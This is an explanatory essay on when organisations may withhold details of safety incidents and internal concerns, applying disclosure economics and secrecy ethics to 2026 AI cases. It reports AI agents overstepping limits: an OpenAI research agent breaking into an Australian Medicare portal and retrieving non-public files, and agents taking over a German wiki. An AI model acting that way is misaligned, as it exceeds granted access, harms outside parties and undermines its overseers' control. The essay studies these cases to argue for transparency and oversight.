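# Disclosing safety incidents and concerns inside organisations: when withholding details is justified and when it hides problems

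## What is disclosed, to whom, and who decides

Organisations that do dangerous work, such as airlines, hospitals, mines and AI developers, must decide whom to tell about each accident, near miss or internal warning, how much to tell them, and how soon. Disclosure lets other people protect themselves and lets the organisation learn. It can also expose a patient's records, show attackers a method that works, or ruin someone's reputation before anyone has checked the facts. The people who decide often stand to lose from disclosure, so outsiders can have trouble telling whether they are withholding details for a good reason or to protect themselves.

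A breach in Australia in 2026 involved most of these difficulties. On 19 June an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or opening websites) was researching medical spending inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The government later tabled its e-mails about the breach in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence of events. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime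 minister's office heard on 19 September. The prime minister told the public on 24 September and complained of OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. Some of the delay was a failure to notice, but OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days between its internal record and its e-mail. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The victim, Services Australia, also preferred to limit publicity, and its head of information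 security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

### Incidents, near misses and concerns

An *incident* is an event in which a system, person or process caused harm or broke a safety limit. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a nurse drawing up the wrong drug and noticing before injecting it. A *concern* is a member's warning about a risk, a practice or a leader's conduct, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

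Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has already happened. The definition matters because staff use it to decide what to record. Industries with long experience of danger routinely collect near misses, since each one exposes a hazard before it causes harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

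A concern that rests only on one person's judgement is still worth reporting. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which has a category for AI safety concerns, tells staff who are unsure whether they have seen misconduct to report it anyway, because early reports catch problems while they are small.

Concerns about a leader are the hardest to handle. A manager deciding whether to disclose a failed valve or a misbehaving software agent may be embarrassed by it, but when an employee complains that the chief executive overrode a safety test, the person deciding may be the subject of the complaint. That person can file it as a personnel matter, and personnel matters are confidential for good reasons. An accused leader is also owed fairness, since accusations can be mistaken or malicious. The case for discretion is therefore strong in the same situations where leaders are most tempted to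 abuse it. The evidence is often thinner too, because a spoken warning to a superior may leave no record, while a breach leaves logs that someone can search months later.

In September 2026 OpenAI set up a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Any employee may flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Technical staff decide whether to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. This procedure is at least workable for a model's behaviour, but it would send a complaint about one of those senior leaders to the person accused.

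### One incident, several audiences

An *audience* is any group the organisation may tell. The usual audiences, from closest to the event to furthest, are colleagues, the board, affected parties, regulators, other organisations and the public.

In an invented case, a delivery company is testing an AI agent overnight. The agent gets into a small clinic's booking system through a flaw in a file-transfer program that hundreds of other firms use, and it deletes two days of appointments. A month earlier, an engineer had warned her manager that the agent's network access was too wide, but the manager had kept the test on schedule.

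The company's safety team needs everything, including the logs, the flaw, the exact commands and the engineer's warning. Other staff need the lesson about network access but not the names of the clinic's patients. The board doesn't need the code, but it must hear about the warning and the manager who set it aside, because his subordinates are badly placed to judge him. The clinic needs a phone call within hours, before the cause is known, so that it can restore its bookings and shut the agent out. A regulator, if there is one, needs a dated account that it can check. The maker of the file-transfer program should get the technical details at once, and the program's other users should get them once a fix exists. A summary of what happened, what harm followed and what the company has changed is enough for the public. It should mention that somebody had given a warning but need not name her.

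A company's claim that it disclosed an incident means little unless it also says who was told. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national authorities but not to the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The channel also matters. OpenAI did tell Services Australia, but through an inbox that staff checked once a day.

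### Withholding details and concealing existence

*Withholding details* means saying that an event happened but keeping back some particulars, such as names or a working exploit. *Concealing existence* means not letting an audience learn that the event or concern occurred at all. Legal theorists draw much the same contrast between shallow and deep secrets, terms that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988 and the legal scholar David Pozen later applied to government. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them, and deep if they do not. In an example from Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), an employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret. If she does not know there was a meeting, the secret is deep.

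Someone who knows that a shallow secret exists can ask questions, investigate, complain to a higher authority or take precautions, but the target of a deep secret can do none of this, however vigilant she is, because she does not know it exists. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that people who file freedom-of-information requests cannot request a document they have never heard of. Scheppele concluded that the law should require disclosure of deep secrets unless there are compelling reasons against it. Her cases were private disputes, mainly over contracts, in which one party knew something that the other needed to know. An organisation that has harmed an outsider without the outsider's knowledge fits that pattern closely.

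Her presumption has exceptions. Pozen mentions the surprise birthday party, where the kindness depends on the guest suspecting nothing. A more serious example is an unfixed flaw in a widely used program, because attackers learn where to look once the flaw is announced, even without details. Pozen treats a secret's depth as a continuum that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it.

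Timing matters most in the Australian case. Services Australia did not know about the breach until 10 September. OpenAI's wish to establish the facts was a fair reason to withhold conclusions about how the break-in happened and how far it went, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that it had happened. A short notice would have let Services Australia inspect its logs and close the portal. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, the same day it confirmed the vulnerability.

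In a less clear case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. Reuters reported that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in public. If so, OpenAI hid less than it first appears, since outsiders knew about the type of behaviour though not the event. But only OpenAI could judge whether the behaviour was similar. And an unauthorised takeover of someone else's website breaks a safety limit, whether or not it meets a security team's definition of a breach.

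### Who has to give reasons

*Visible by default* is the rule that an organisation shares incidents and concerns unless someone states a reason not to, so whoever wants to withhold details must justify it. The delivery company above could follow this rule and still restrict the patients' names and the exploit to a few people. But someone would have to write down which details were being withheld, from whom, until when and why. Someone else could then review the reason and disagree.

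If secrecy is the default, the person who wants disclosure has to make the case for it, so information stays secret whenever people are busy or nervous, even if no one intends to hide anything. ITPro quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc", in part because the company often waited until it had several cases to put in one report. Waiting like this is an ordinary editorial habit, but under a presumption of visibility someone would have had to justify the delay for each case.

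Under this rule, stated reasons can become boilerplate, and leaders who judge their own reasons will tend to find them good. Two further arrangements influence whether the rule works.

The people who see trouble first are often the people who caused it. *Just culture* is the practice of not punishing honest errors that are reported, while still punishing recklessness and concealment. People who expect the same punishment whether they confess or are caught will take their chances on not being caught, but careless people have no reason to change if nothing is ever punished. Wei and Heim describe how the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise airlines and pilots, handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over them and can promise anonymity. They note that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold them to account, because the prospect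 of a fine deters the reports people would learn from. Organisations with automated monitoring still need people who are willing to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The other arrangement is *outside oversight*, in which a body the leadership does not control can demand information and act on it. A newspaper can publish what it finds but cannot compel an answer. A safety committee whose members the chief executive can dismiss may see every document and still be unable to act against him. If no body has these powers and is also independent of the leadership, nobody tests the leadership's reasons for secrecy. A member of the organisation whose concern is not resolved internally then has to either drop it or go to outsiders who may be unable to help.

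### Why AI companies are the main example

AI developers work under partial oversight of this kind, because reporting laws exist but leave gaps. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover. The Next Web found that the takeover did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories either. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". That opinion piece calls transparency the only viable check on AI companies where binding regulation is absent. This is a little overstated, since victims and journalists have uncovered some incidents on their own. The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only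 after third parties had made them public.

Still, most of what is known about these events comes from the developers. Many of the events begin in internal training and testing, and the records are on the company's machines. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it might never have become known without the company's e-mail. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents and is spending over $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data for more. No outsider could repeat that search. The fullest early account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also drew on OpenAI's own records, which the company discussed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have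 also reported incidents, months after they happened.

This dependence limits what readers can conclude from the public record. When OpenAI released six cases with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it warned that they were individual instances and did not show how often its models misbehave. The warning is correct, and it applies to any set of cases that the discloser chose. A company that publishes twenty incidents may be more dangerous than one that publishes two, or it may just be more open about its incidents.

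For that reason the evidence has to come from several places, most of them outside AI. We can use theory to work out what a self-interested organisation would reveal and what a careful audience should infer from its silence. Law and ethics provide the accepted grounds for withholding and ways to test whether a case meets them. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of being watched, though mostly with low stakes and among strangers. Field records from aviation, hospitals, mines and company filings cover years of real accidents, but only those that somebody wrote down. The AI incidents of 2026 show how companies chose under pressure, though largely in the companies' own words. Written policies show what an organisation has promised its members, but not whether it will keep the promise when the complaint is about the person in charge.

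## What theory predicts when an organisation chooses what to reveal

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately concluded that under ideal conditions a seller would reveal everything about a product even if no law required it, because customers would assume the worst about whatever he left out. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that knows more about its safety record than its audience does. Real organisations do withhold information, and later theorists have worked out which of the ideal conditions fail and what might repair them.

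### Why silence can amount to an admission

Suppose five organisations have safety records rated 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, with 100 the best. Each can prove its rating at no cost. Outsiders know the five ratings but not which organisation has which. If all five stay silent, outsiders can only assume each has the average rating, 50.

1. The organisation rated 100 publishes, because the truth is better than 50. The average of the four silent organisations falls to 37.5.
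2. The organisation rated 75 publishes, and the average of the remaining three falls to 25.
3. The organisation rated 50 publishes, and the average of the last two falls to 12.5.
4. The organisation rated 25 publishes. Outsiders now know that the one silent organisation has the rating of 0.

Economists call this process unravelling. Outsiders who foresee the result can treat any silence as a rating of 0 from the start.

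Vagueness fails for the same reason, as Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He describes a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because he would have said if it held more. By this logic, when a company announces that an incident affected "a limited number of customers", readers should assume the largest number the phrase allows.

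Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a short proof that a buyer who understands a salesman's motives always learns the truth if the salesman is able to show him everything. Because the salesman has that option, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the truth deserves. The buyer's opinions are also right on average, because he understands the salesman's motives. Since they are never too low, they can never be too high either. Milgrom calls this buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

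The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Whatever the organisation discloses is true, because outsiders can check it or the law punishes lies.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Outsiders know that the organisation has the information.
- Everyone agrees on which records are better, and the organisation wants the highest assessment it can get.
- Outsiders notice silence, draw the harshest conclusion from it and act on that conclusion.

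Grossman distinguished between claims that can be checked and claims that can't. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but nobody can verify his claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A company's statement that it takes safety seriously can't be verified either, so outsiders should treat it as if the company had said nothing.

The last assumption is also a strong one. People may not think about what nobody has told them, which is why economists have run laboratory tests of unravelling. Even a suspicious audience needs some way to act on its suspicion. Grossman's buyers can offer less money, but a patient whose records are held in a national insurance system can't go elsewhere, so the organisation loses little if she is suspicious.

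### When outsiders cannot tell whether anyone looked

The theory's weakest assumption for incidents is that outsiders know the organisation has something to disclose. On most days there is nothing to report, so silence is normal. An organisation may also be silent because it never checked. OpenAI was silent about the Medicare breach before and after noticing it, and nobody outside the company could have told whether it had noticed.

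Milgrom admitted that he had assumed buyers could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the best-known version of his answer, shareholders don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

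Suppose the quality of an organisation's record is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability *p*, the organisation has examined its record and knows the quality. Otherwise it doesn't know and can't prove that it doesn't. Let *t* be the quality that outsiders expect of an organisation that publishes nothing. An organisation that knows its record's quality publishes the record if the quality is above *t* and hides it if the quality is below *t*.

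The silent organisations are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all organisations never looked, and their average quality is ½. A share *p* × *t* looked and found something worse than *t*, and their average quality is *t*/2. If outsiders understand this, the value they put on silence must equal the average of the mixture:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

The solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). In his lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the Stanford accounting scholar Kevin Smith proves that the general version of the model always has exactly one such threshold and that it lies below the average quality.

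| Chance that the organisation has looked (*p*) | Value of silence (*t*) | Share of silent organisations that are hiding a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

An organisation with a record of 0.3 would hide it in the first row and publish it in the second. The threshold for hiding depends on how much of its operations outsiders think the organisation examines. If it examines 90% but outsiders assume half, it can hide any record below 0.41. Once it publishes the true figure, it can hide only records below 0.24. Dye reached a similar result by another route in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. He found that the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the threshold below which it withholds.

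An organisation can make its silence more informative by publishing how much it monitors, such as the share of patient charts a hospital reviews for errors or the share of training runs an AI developer monitors. It should commit to this before the results come in, because an organisation that has just found something bad would like outsiders to think it rarely looks. A regular report that appears even when there are no incidents to report has a similar effect. A missing report attracts attention, and falsely reporting zero is a lie that someone may later expose, whereas saying nothing leaves no false statement to expose.

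The company has to report its coverage figure honestly, and the checks it counts have to be able to find problems. A company can run a filter over every log, but if the filter misses most of what goes wrong, outsiders learn very little from a coverage of 100%.

Withholding also harms organisations that have nothing to hide. Those that never looked have an average quality of 0.5, but in the second row outsiders value them at 0.24, because most of the other silent organisations are hiding something. They would like to prove that they know nothing, but the law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor can't certify this, because he has no means of discovering what a firm knows. They add that the state has powers a private auditor lacks, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath. This is a strong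 practical argument for outside oversight, because a body with those powers can find out whether a silent organisation is withholding something.

### When disclosure is costly

An organisation sometimes stays silent even when outsiders know it has the information, because publishing would cost too much. Robert Verrecchia modelled this in 1983. As Smith presents the model, a firm publishes only if doing so would raise its valuation by more than the cost of disclosure, which may be the expense of verifying the information or the harm from competitors reading it.

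Suppose publishing lowers the payoff of each of the same five organisations by 15 points. The organisations rated 100, 75 and 50 still publish. The organisation rated 25 would get 10 by publishing and 12.5 by staying silent alongside the worst organisation, so it stays silent. Unravelling stops with two organisations left, and outsiders can't tell the mediocre one from the terrible one. If publishing had lowered payoffs by only 10 points, the organisation rated 25 would have got 15 by publishing, and unravelling would have continued until only the worst organisation was silent.

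When disclosure would do real harm, honest organisations have a reason to stay silent, which dishonest ones can use as an excuse. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it assumes the same disclosure cost whatever the firm has to reveal. This matters a good deal for incidents, because publishing a working exploit may do serious damage, while saying that a breach occurred usually causes little more than embarrassment. Unless the announcement alone would lead attackers to an unfixed flaw, outsiders can reasonably assume the worst when an organisation won't say whether a breach occurred.

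The costs and benefits of disclosure also fall on different people. Smith notes that disclosure leaves a firm's price unchanged on average, because good news for one firm is bad news for those that stay silent. A firm that considers only its own costs would therefore prefer to commit never to disclose. But outsiders may gain. When an airline describes how a valve jammed, other airlines can check the same valve without paying for the information. Left to themselves, organisations will publish fewer of these lessons than everyone together would want, even if none has anything shameful to hide.

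Managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers issue pessimistic forecasts. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for frankness or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet too long. Both motives depend on future consequences, so they are weaker in a manager who expects to leave next year or who thinks nobody will ever find out.

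### Whether forced disclosure discourages looking

If voluntary disclosure leaves so much hidden, a law or an internal rule could require organisations to publish whatever they find, but people may then stop looking for problems.

Polinsky and Shavell modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do. A firm that tests must publish the result under mandatory disclosure, but under voluntary disclosure it publishes only good results. In their model, firms test more under the voluntary rule, partly because they can withhold bad results. They also test more because customers suspect that a firm that has published nothing may be withholding a bad result, and so assume its product is riskier than average. Under mandatory disclosure, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume an average risk.

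Customers see all the results of fewer tests if companies must disclose them, and only the good results of more tests if disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, but found no simple condition that determines which.

A small calculation illustrates the effect. A test costs an organisation 1. It has a 0.2 chance of finding a problem, and fixing the problem saves the organisation 10. If the organisation can keep the result private, the test is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Now suppose the organisation must publish any problem it finds, and publication brings a penalty in fines, lost customers and embarrassment.

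- With a penalty of 8, the test is worth 0.2 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −0.6.
- With a penalty of 4, the test is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) − 1 = +0.2.

The break-even penalty is 5. Above that, the organisation skips the test and the problem remains. The organisation still complies fully with the disclosure rule, because it has no test result to disclose.

This calculation assumes that problems nobody looks for are never discovered. Suppose instead that half of them are discovered anyway and draw the same penalty of 8. The organisation then loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.8 on average if it skips the test and 0.6 if it tests, so it tests. The objection to forced disclosure is therefore strongest for problems that only the organisation could discover. Much of what happens inside an AI company's training runs fits this description, unlike a plane crash, which outsiders would notice.

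One reply is to require a minimum amount of testing. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Regulators can only require tests they have thought of. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't test whether the smoke is poisonous. An organisation without a regulator can still set its own minimum, such as which logs it keeps and who reviews them, and treat failing to meet it as a breach in itself. Publishing the monitoring figure also helps, because an organisation that responds to a disclosure rule by monitoring less will have to publish a falling number.

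Another response is to reduce the penalty for organisations that report themselves. In the example, any penalty below 5 is enough. A regulator can reduce a fine, and a manager can decide not to discipline an engineer who owns up, but neither can control how customers and journalists react.

Making an organisation pay for the harm it does also changes its incentives to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if firms must compensate every victim whether or not they were careful, customers no longer mind the risk and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. If customers can also protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with food, the firm gains from revealing bad news because a warning can prevent injuries it would otherwise have to pay for. This result depends on victims knowing that somebody harmed them and who it was, so they can't claim compensation if the organisation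 conceals the event.

In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. He concluded that sellers who are free to keep quiet will spend too much on acquiring information, and that disclosure should be mandatory for them. He distinguished information that can raise the value of what is being sold from mere foreknowledge. Safety tests usually produce the first kind, because someone can fix the problems they reveal, so too little testing seems a more serious danger than too much. But that danger is a better reason for requiring minimum testing and keeping penalties moderate than for letting organisations bury results, since other people may be exposed to the same problem.

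### Seeing decisions and seeing outcomes

The discussion so far has treated the organisation as one person. In practice, its members know that their colleagues and superiors are judging them, and they act differently depending on what their superiors can see. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat found that, in his model, observing the consequences of an expert's decisions improves those decisions, while observing the decisions themselves can make them worse.

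His numerical example can be applied to an imaginary control room where engineers must decide whether an alarm means a real fault, which it does half the time. Half the engineers are skilled, though they don't know it. A skilled engineer always recognises a real fault, but when there is no fault he reads the instruments correctly only half the time. An unskilled engineer reads them correctly half the time whether or not there is a fault. An engineer who reads "fault" is therefore more likely to be skilled (a chance of 3/5) than one who reads "no fault" (1/3).

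If managers see each engineer's call as well as how it turned out, an engineer who reads "no fault" has a reason to call a fault anyway. If there is a fault, managers will put his chance of being skilled at 2/3, whereas the honest call would have reduced it to zero. If there is no fault, they will put it at 1/2 whichever call he made. The engineers therefore stop calling honestly and all make the same call regardless of what they read. They are right half the time, and the managers learn nothing about who is skilled.

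If managers see only whether an engineer's call was right, he does best by following his reading. His calls are then right 5/8 of the time, and the managers also learn something about his skill.

People conform only when one reading is much more flattering than the other. If skilled engineers mistook a sound system for a faulty one no more than a quarter of the time, they could report honestly even under observation, and the managers would benefit from watching. Prat also found that people are less tempted to conform when the consequences are more likely to come out, because making the flattering call then often fails. He concluded that organisations should not reveal a decision before outsiders can see its results. When he wrote, more than 30 countries had open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while a decision was under way. Sweden released internal recommendations only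 after officials had implemented the decision.

Prat's model supports keeping the notes of an unfinished investigation private for a time, so that investigators can suggest an unpopular theory without worrying about how it looks. It doesn't support keeping the notes private permanently. It also doesn't support hiding the incident, because the model's argument for privacy applies to people's actions, and the incident is a consequence.

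*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, showed that judging people by the consequences of their decisions can also do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fire, and that evacuating a building causes a loss of 1 while staying through a fire causes a loss of 100. Staying has an expected loss of 10, so the manager should evacuate. But a manager who wants a record of being right will predict no fire and be right nine times out of ten. Safety work involves many choices like this. Near misses are also hard to judge by results, because by definition nothing bad came of them. A board that looks only at outcomes could not distinguish a crew that followed the checklist from one that skipped it and got lucky.

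The model also leaves out misconduct, since Prat's experts want only to look able. Prat cites Bengt Holmström's 1979 finding that more information about an agent never harms the employer when the concern is the agent's effort and the parties can base contracts on what they observe. A chief executive who overrides a safety test to meet a launch date poses a different problem from an expert who suppresses a useful hunch. The board needs to know about the override when it happens, because it may cause an accident.

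### How audiences treat those who disclose

Readers' reactions also affect what organisations disclose. Jeff Kaufman wrote *Responsible Transparency Consumption* (2016) for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good and expect their charities to be open about mistakes. He observed that everything is private by default, since writing a report takes effort and no one notices if it never appears. If an organisation volunteers a failure that nobody would otherwise have known about and readers respond harshly, that organisation and others watching will be slower to volunteer failures in future.

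Kaufman thinks readers can safely apply more pressure where the custom of disclosure is stronger. If nearly every organisation discloses its failures, harsh criticism won't stop them, and a failure at one organisation but not at others suggests that it performs worse. Where the custom is weak, an organisation that discloses a failure may be no worse than the rest, and Kaufman advises readers against pushing the norm "harder than it can stand". A commenter on the post adds that readers used to flattering reports discount everything they read, so they will judge a plain account more harshly than its writer intended.

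The worked example above supports Kaufman more than he might have expected. When outsiders think there is an even chance that an organisation has looked at its record, they rate one that knows its record is 0.2 at 0.2 if it publishes and 0.41 if it doesn't. This gap arises even without anger or unfairness, as long as readers believe what is published and rate silent organisations at their average, and any outrage widens it.

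But readers can't forgive everything an organisation confesses. People whose data or health suffered have claims that a frank report doesn't settle. If confessing removed every penalty, a careless organisation could confess every month and change nothing. Kaufman's argument also applies only to failures that would otherwise have stayed unknown. A company that confesses after a journalist calls about a failure gives its readers much less new information and earns much less credit.

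The two demands are compatible if the penalty for a failure is moderate and the penalty for hiding one is heavy. In the testing example, a penalty of 4 for a reported problem was low enough to keep the organisation looking for problems. If it finds one, and a hidden problem has a one in four chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 16 for the expected penalty to be higher than the 4 for reporting it. Readers can apply the same principle by being firm about repairs and compensation and saving their anger for concealment.

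The required penalty rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 400, which few organisations could pay and few authorities would impose. For an incident like the Medicare breach, which might never have become known without OpenAI's own e-mail, heavier penalties achieve little unless discovery also becomes more likely. The chance of discovery depends largely on whether employees who know about the incident can safely report it to someone who will act.

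## Reasons for withholding details, and how to test each one

Punishing concealment more heavily than failure is fair only if people know in advance what counts as concealment. Every organisation has some information it should keep private, so its members need a list of acceptable reasons for withholding details, with a limit on each, rather than a flat ban on secrecy.

### Secrecy about people and secrecy about power

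The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote *Secrets* (1982), the best-known book on the ethics of secrecy. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her definition of keeping a secret as deliberately stopping information, or evidence of it, from reaching another person. By this definition, OpenAI kept the Medicare breach secret during the 29 days between recording it internally and e-mailing Services Australia, but not before anyone there had noticed it.

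Bok thought that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. People need some control over what others know of their identity, plans, actions and property, and Lee quotes her view that without it they "could not remain either sane or free". She was less accepting of secrecy in institutions. King, in *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a 1983 review, reads her as defending personal secrets but leaning towards disclosure in public life, because secrecy gives insiders power over outsiders. It can also damage the insiders' judgement, since a group that hears no outside criticism tends to overrate itself.

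Organisations often keep justified and unjustified secrets in the same files. Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work*, observe that a hospital is right to keep patients' records secret but wrong to conceal malpractice. A surgeon's error differs from a patient's diagnosis because it concerns what the hospital did to her rather than her own life.

The case for disclosure also depends on who is asking. A government can't keep things private from the citizens it answers to in the way a reading group can from strangers. The Blog of the APA (2026) argues that citizens can't hold officials to account without knowing what they do and why. A company or charity answers to fewer people than a government does, but it still answers to its board, its staff and anyone it harms. They have a stronger claim to know about an incident than a curious stranger.

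King complained that Bok was so balanced that some of her precepts were empty. For example, she wrote that leaks may be inappropriate when the leaker acts in malice or error, which doesn't help someone decide whether to leak. But he also credited her with a rule that an organisation can use when some secrecy is unavoidable. It can keep the secrets, but its reasons for keeping them must be open to public discussion.

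### Defending the rule in public

Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The test applies to the principle, not the individual act. Police can announce that they carry out surprise raids, even though announcing the date of a raid would defeat its purpose. Similarly, a software company can publish the rule "we withhold the details of a flaw until users can install a fix" without mentioning any particular flaw. It could hardly publish a rule that it withholds incidents that would embarrass it.

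The result depends on how broadly the rule is worded. "We withhold information when there is a legitimate reason" would pass easily and permit almost anything, while a rule that named the date of the raid would fail even though the raid was proper. A sensible rule for an organisation is specific enough that an employee could apply it to a particular file and a stranger could check whether she did so correctly. It names the kind of information, the audience, the harm and the end date.

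Power can also distort the test. In one of Kant's examples, a ruler with irresistible force can openly declare that he will execute rebels, because announcing it doesn't weaken him. A dominant employer could likewise publish a rule forbidding staff to discuss accidents, and the rule would still work. The test is therefore useful only if one asks whether the people harmed by the rule could reasonably accept it, not just whether the organisation could get away with announcing it.

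Opposition to a rule does not always count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the philosopher David Luban's suggestion that opposition shows a principle to be unjust only if the opposition has a morally good basis. Patients have such a basis when they object to a rule that leaves them ignorant of an injury, whereas burglars who object to a rule that keeps alarm codes secret do not. A rule that passes Kant's test may still be wrong, because the test can show that a rule is unjust but not that it is just.

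In rare cases an organisation may refuse even to confirm that a record exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. The encyclopedia considers such refusals defensible if the public can discuss the grounds for them and somebody checks how officials use these refusals. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further, and thought the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. If an organisation followed him, outsiders could not object to its rules on secrecy because they would not know about them.

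### What a stated reason should contain

Anyone who wants to withhold details should write down what harm disclosure would do, the minimum that must be withheld to prevent that harm, who must not see the withheld details, and when the restriction ends. The table gives typical answers for each legitimate reason.

| Whom or what the secrecy protects | Harm from disclosure | Least to hold back | From whom | Until when |
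|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who reported a problem | Retaliation | Name and identifying details | Everyone who doesn't need them to investigate | The person agrees |
| A person the incident harmed | Exposure of private facts | Name and records | Everyone except those helping that person | The person agrees |
| A person under accusation | Punishment before anyone has checked | Name and particulars | People outside the inquiry | A finding |
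| Users of software with an unfixed flaw | Attacks | Technical details, occasionally the product's name | Everyone who can't help fix it | A fix or a deadline |
| Potential victims of an attack method that no fix would stop | Attacks | Working instructions | Everyone without a defensive use for them | A regular review |
| An unfinished investigation | Spoiled evidence, false conclusions | Statements and theories | Witnesses, suspects and the public | A dated final report |
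| A third party's confidence | A broken promise | What the third party confided | People outside the agreement | The third party agrees |
| Legal advice | Less candid advice | The advice itself | Opponents and the public | Often indefinitely |
| A trade secret | Copying by competitors | The code, formula or method | Competitors and the public | It loses its commercial value |

None of these reasons justifies hiding that an incident happened, except occasionally when just announcing a flaw would guide attackers. Each reason also still allows some audience to receive the full account.

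### Names and identities

Removing a person's name from a report is much easier than removing everything else that could identify them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends that standard reports on security incidents avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain a good number of cases, because a rare combination of categories can identify someone. Without a narrative, however, readers can't learn how one small decision led to the next. The paper suggests different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing the incident and for court cases, so investigators can keep the narrative while the public gets the categories. European aviation law already requires de-identification and protects the people who report.

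American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The public can therefore read that a crew missed a warning without hearing the pilots' last words. International rules let a state use recordings for purposes other than accident investigation only if an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

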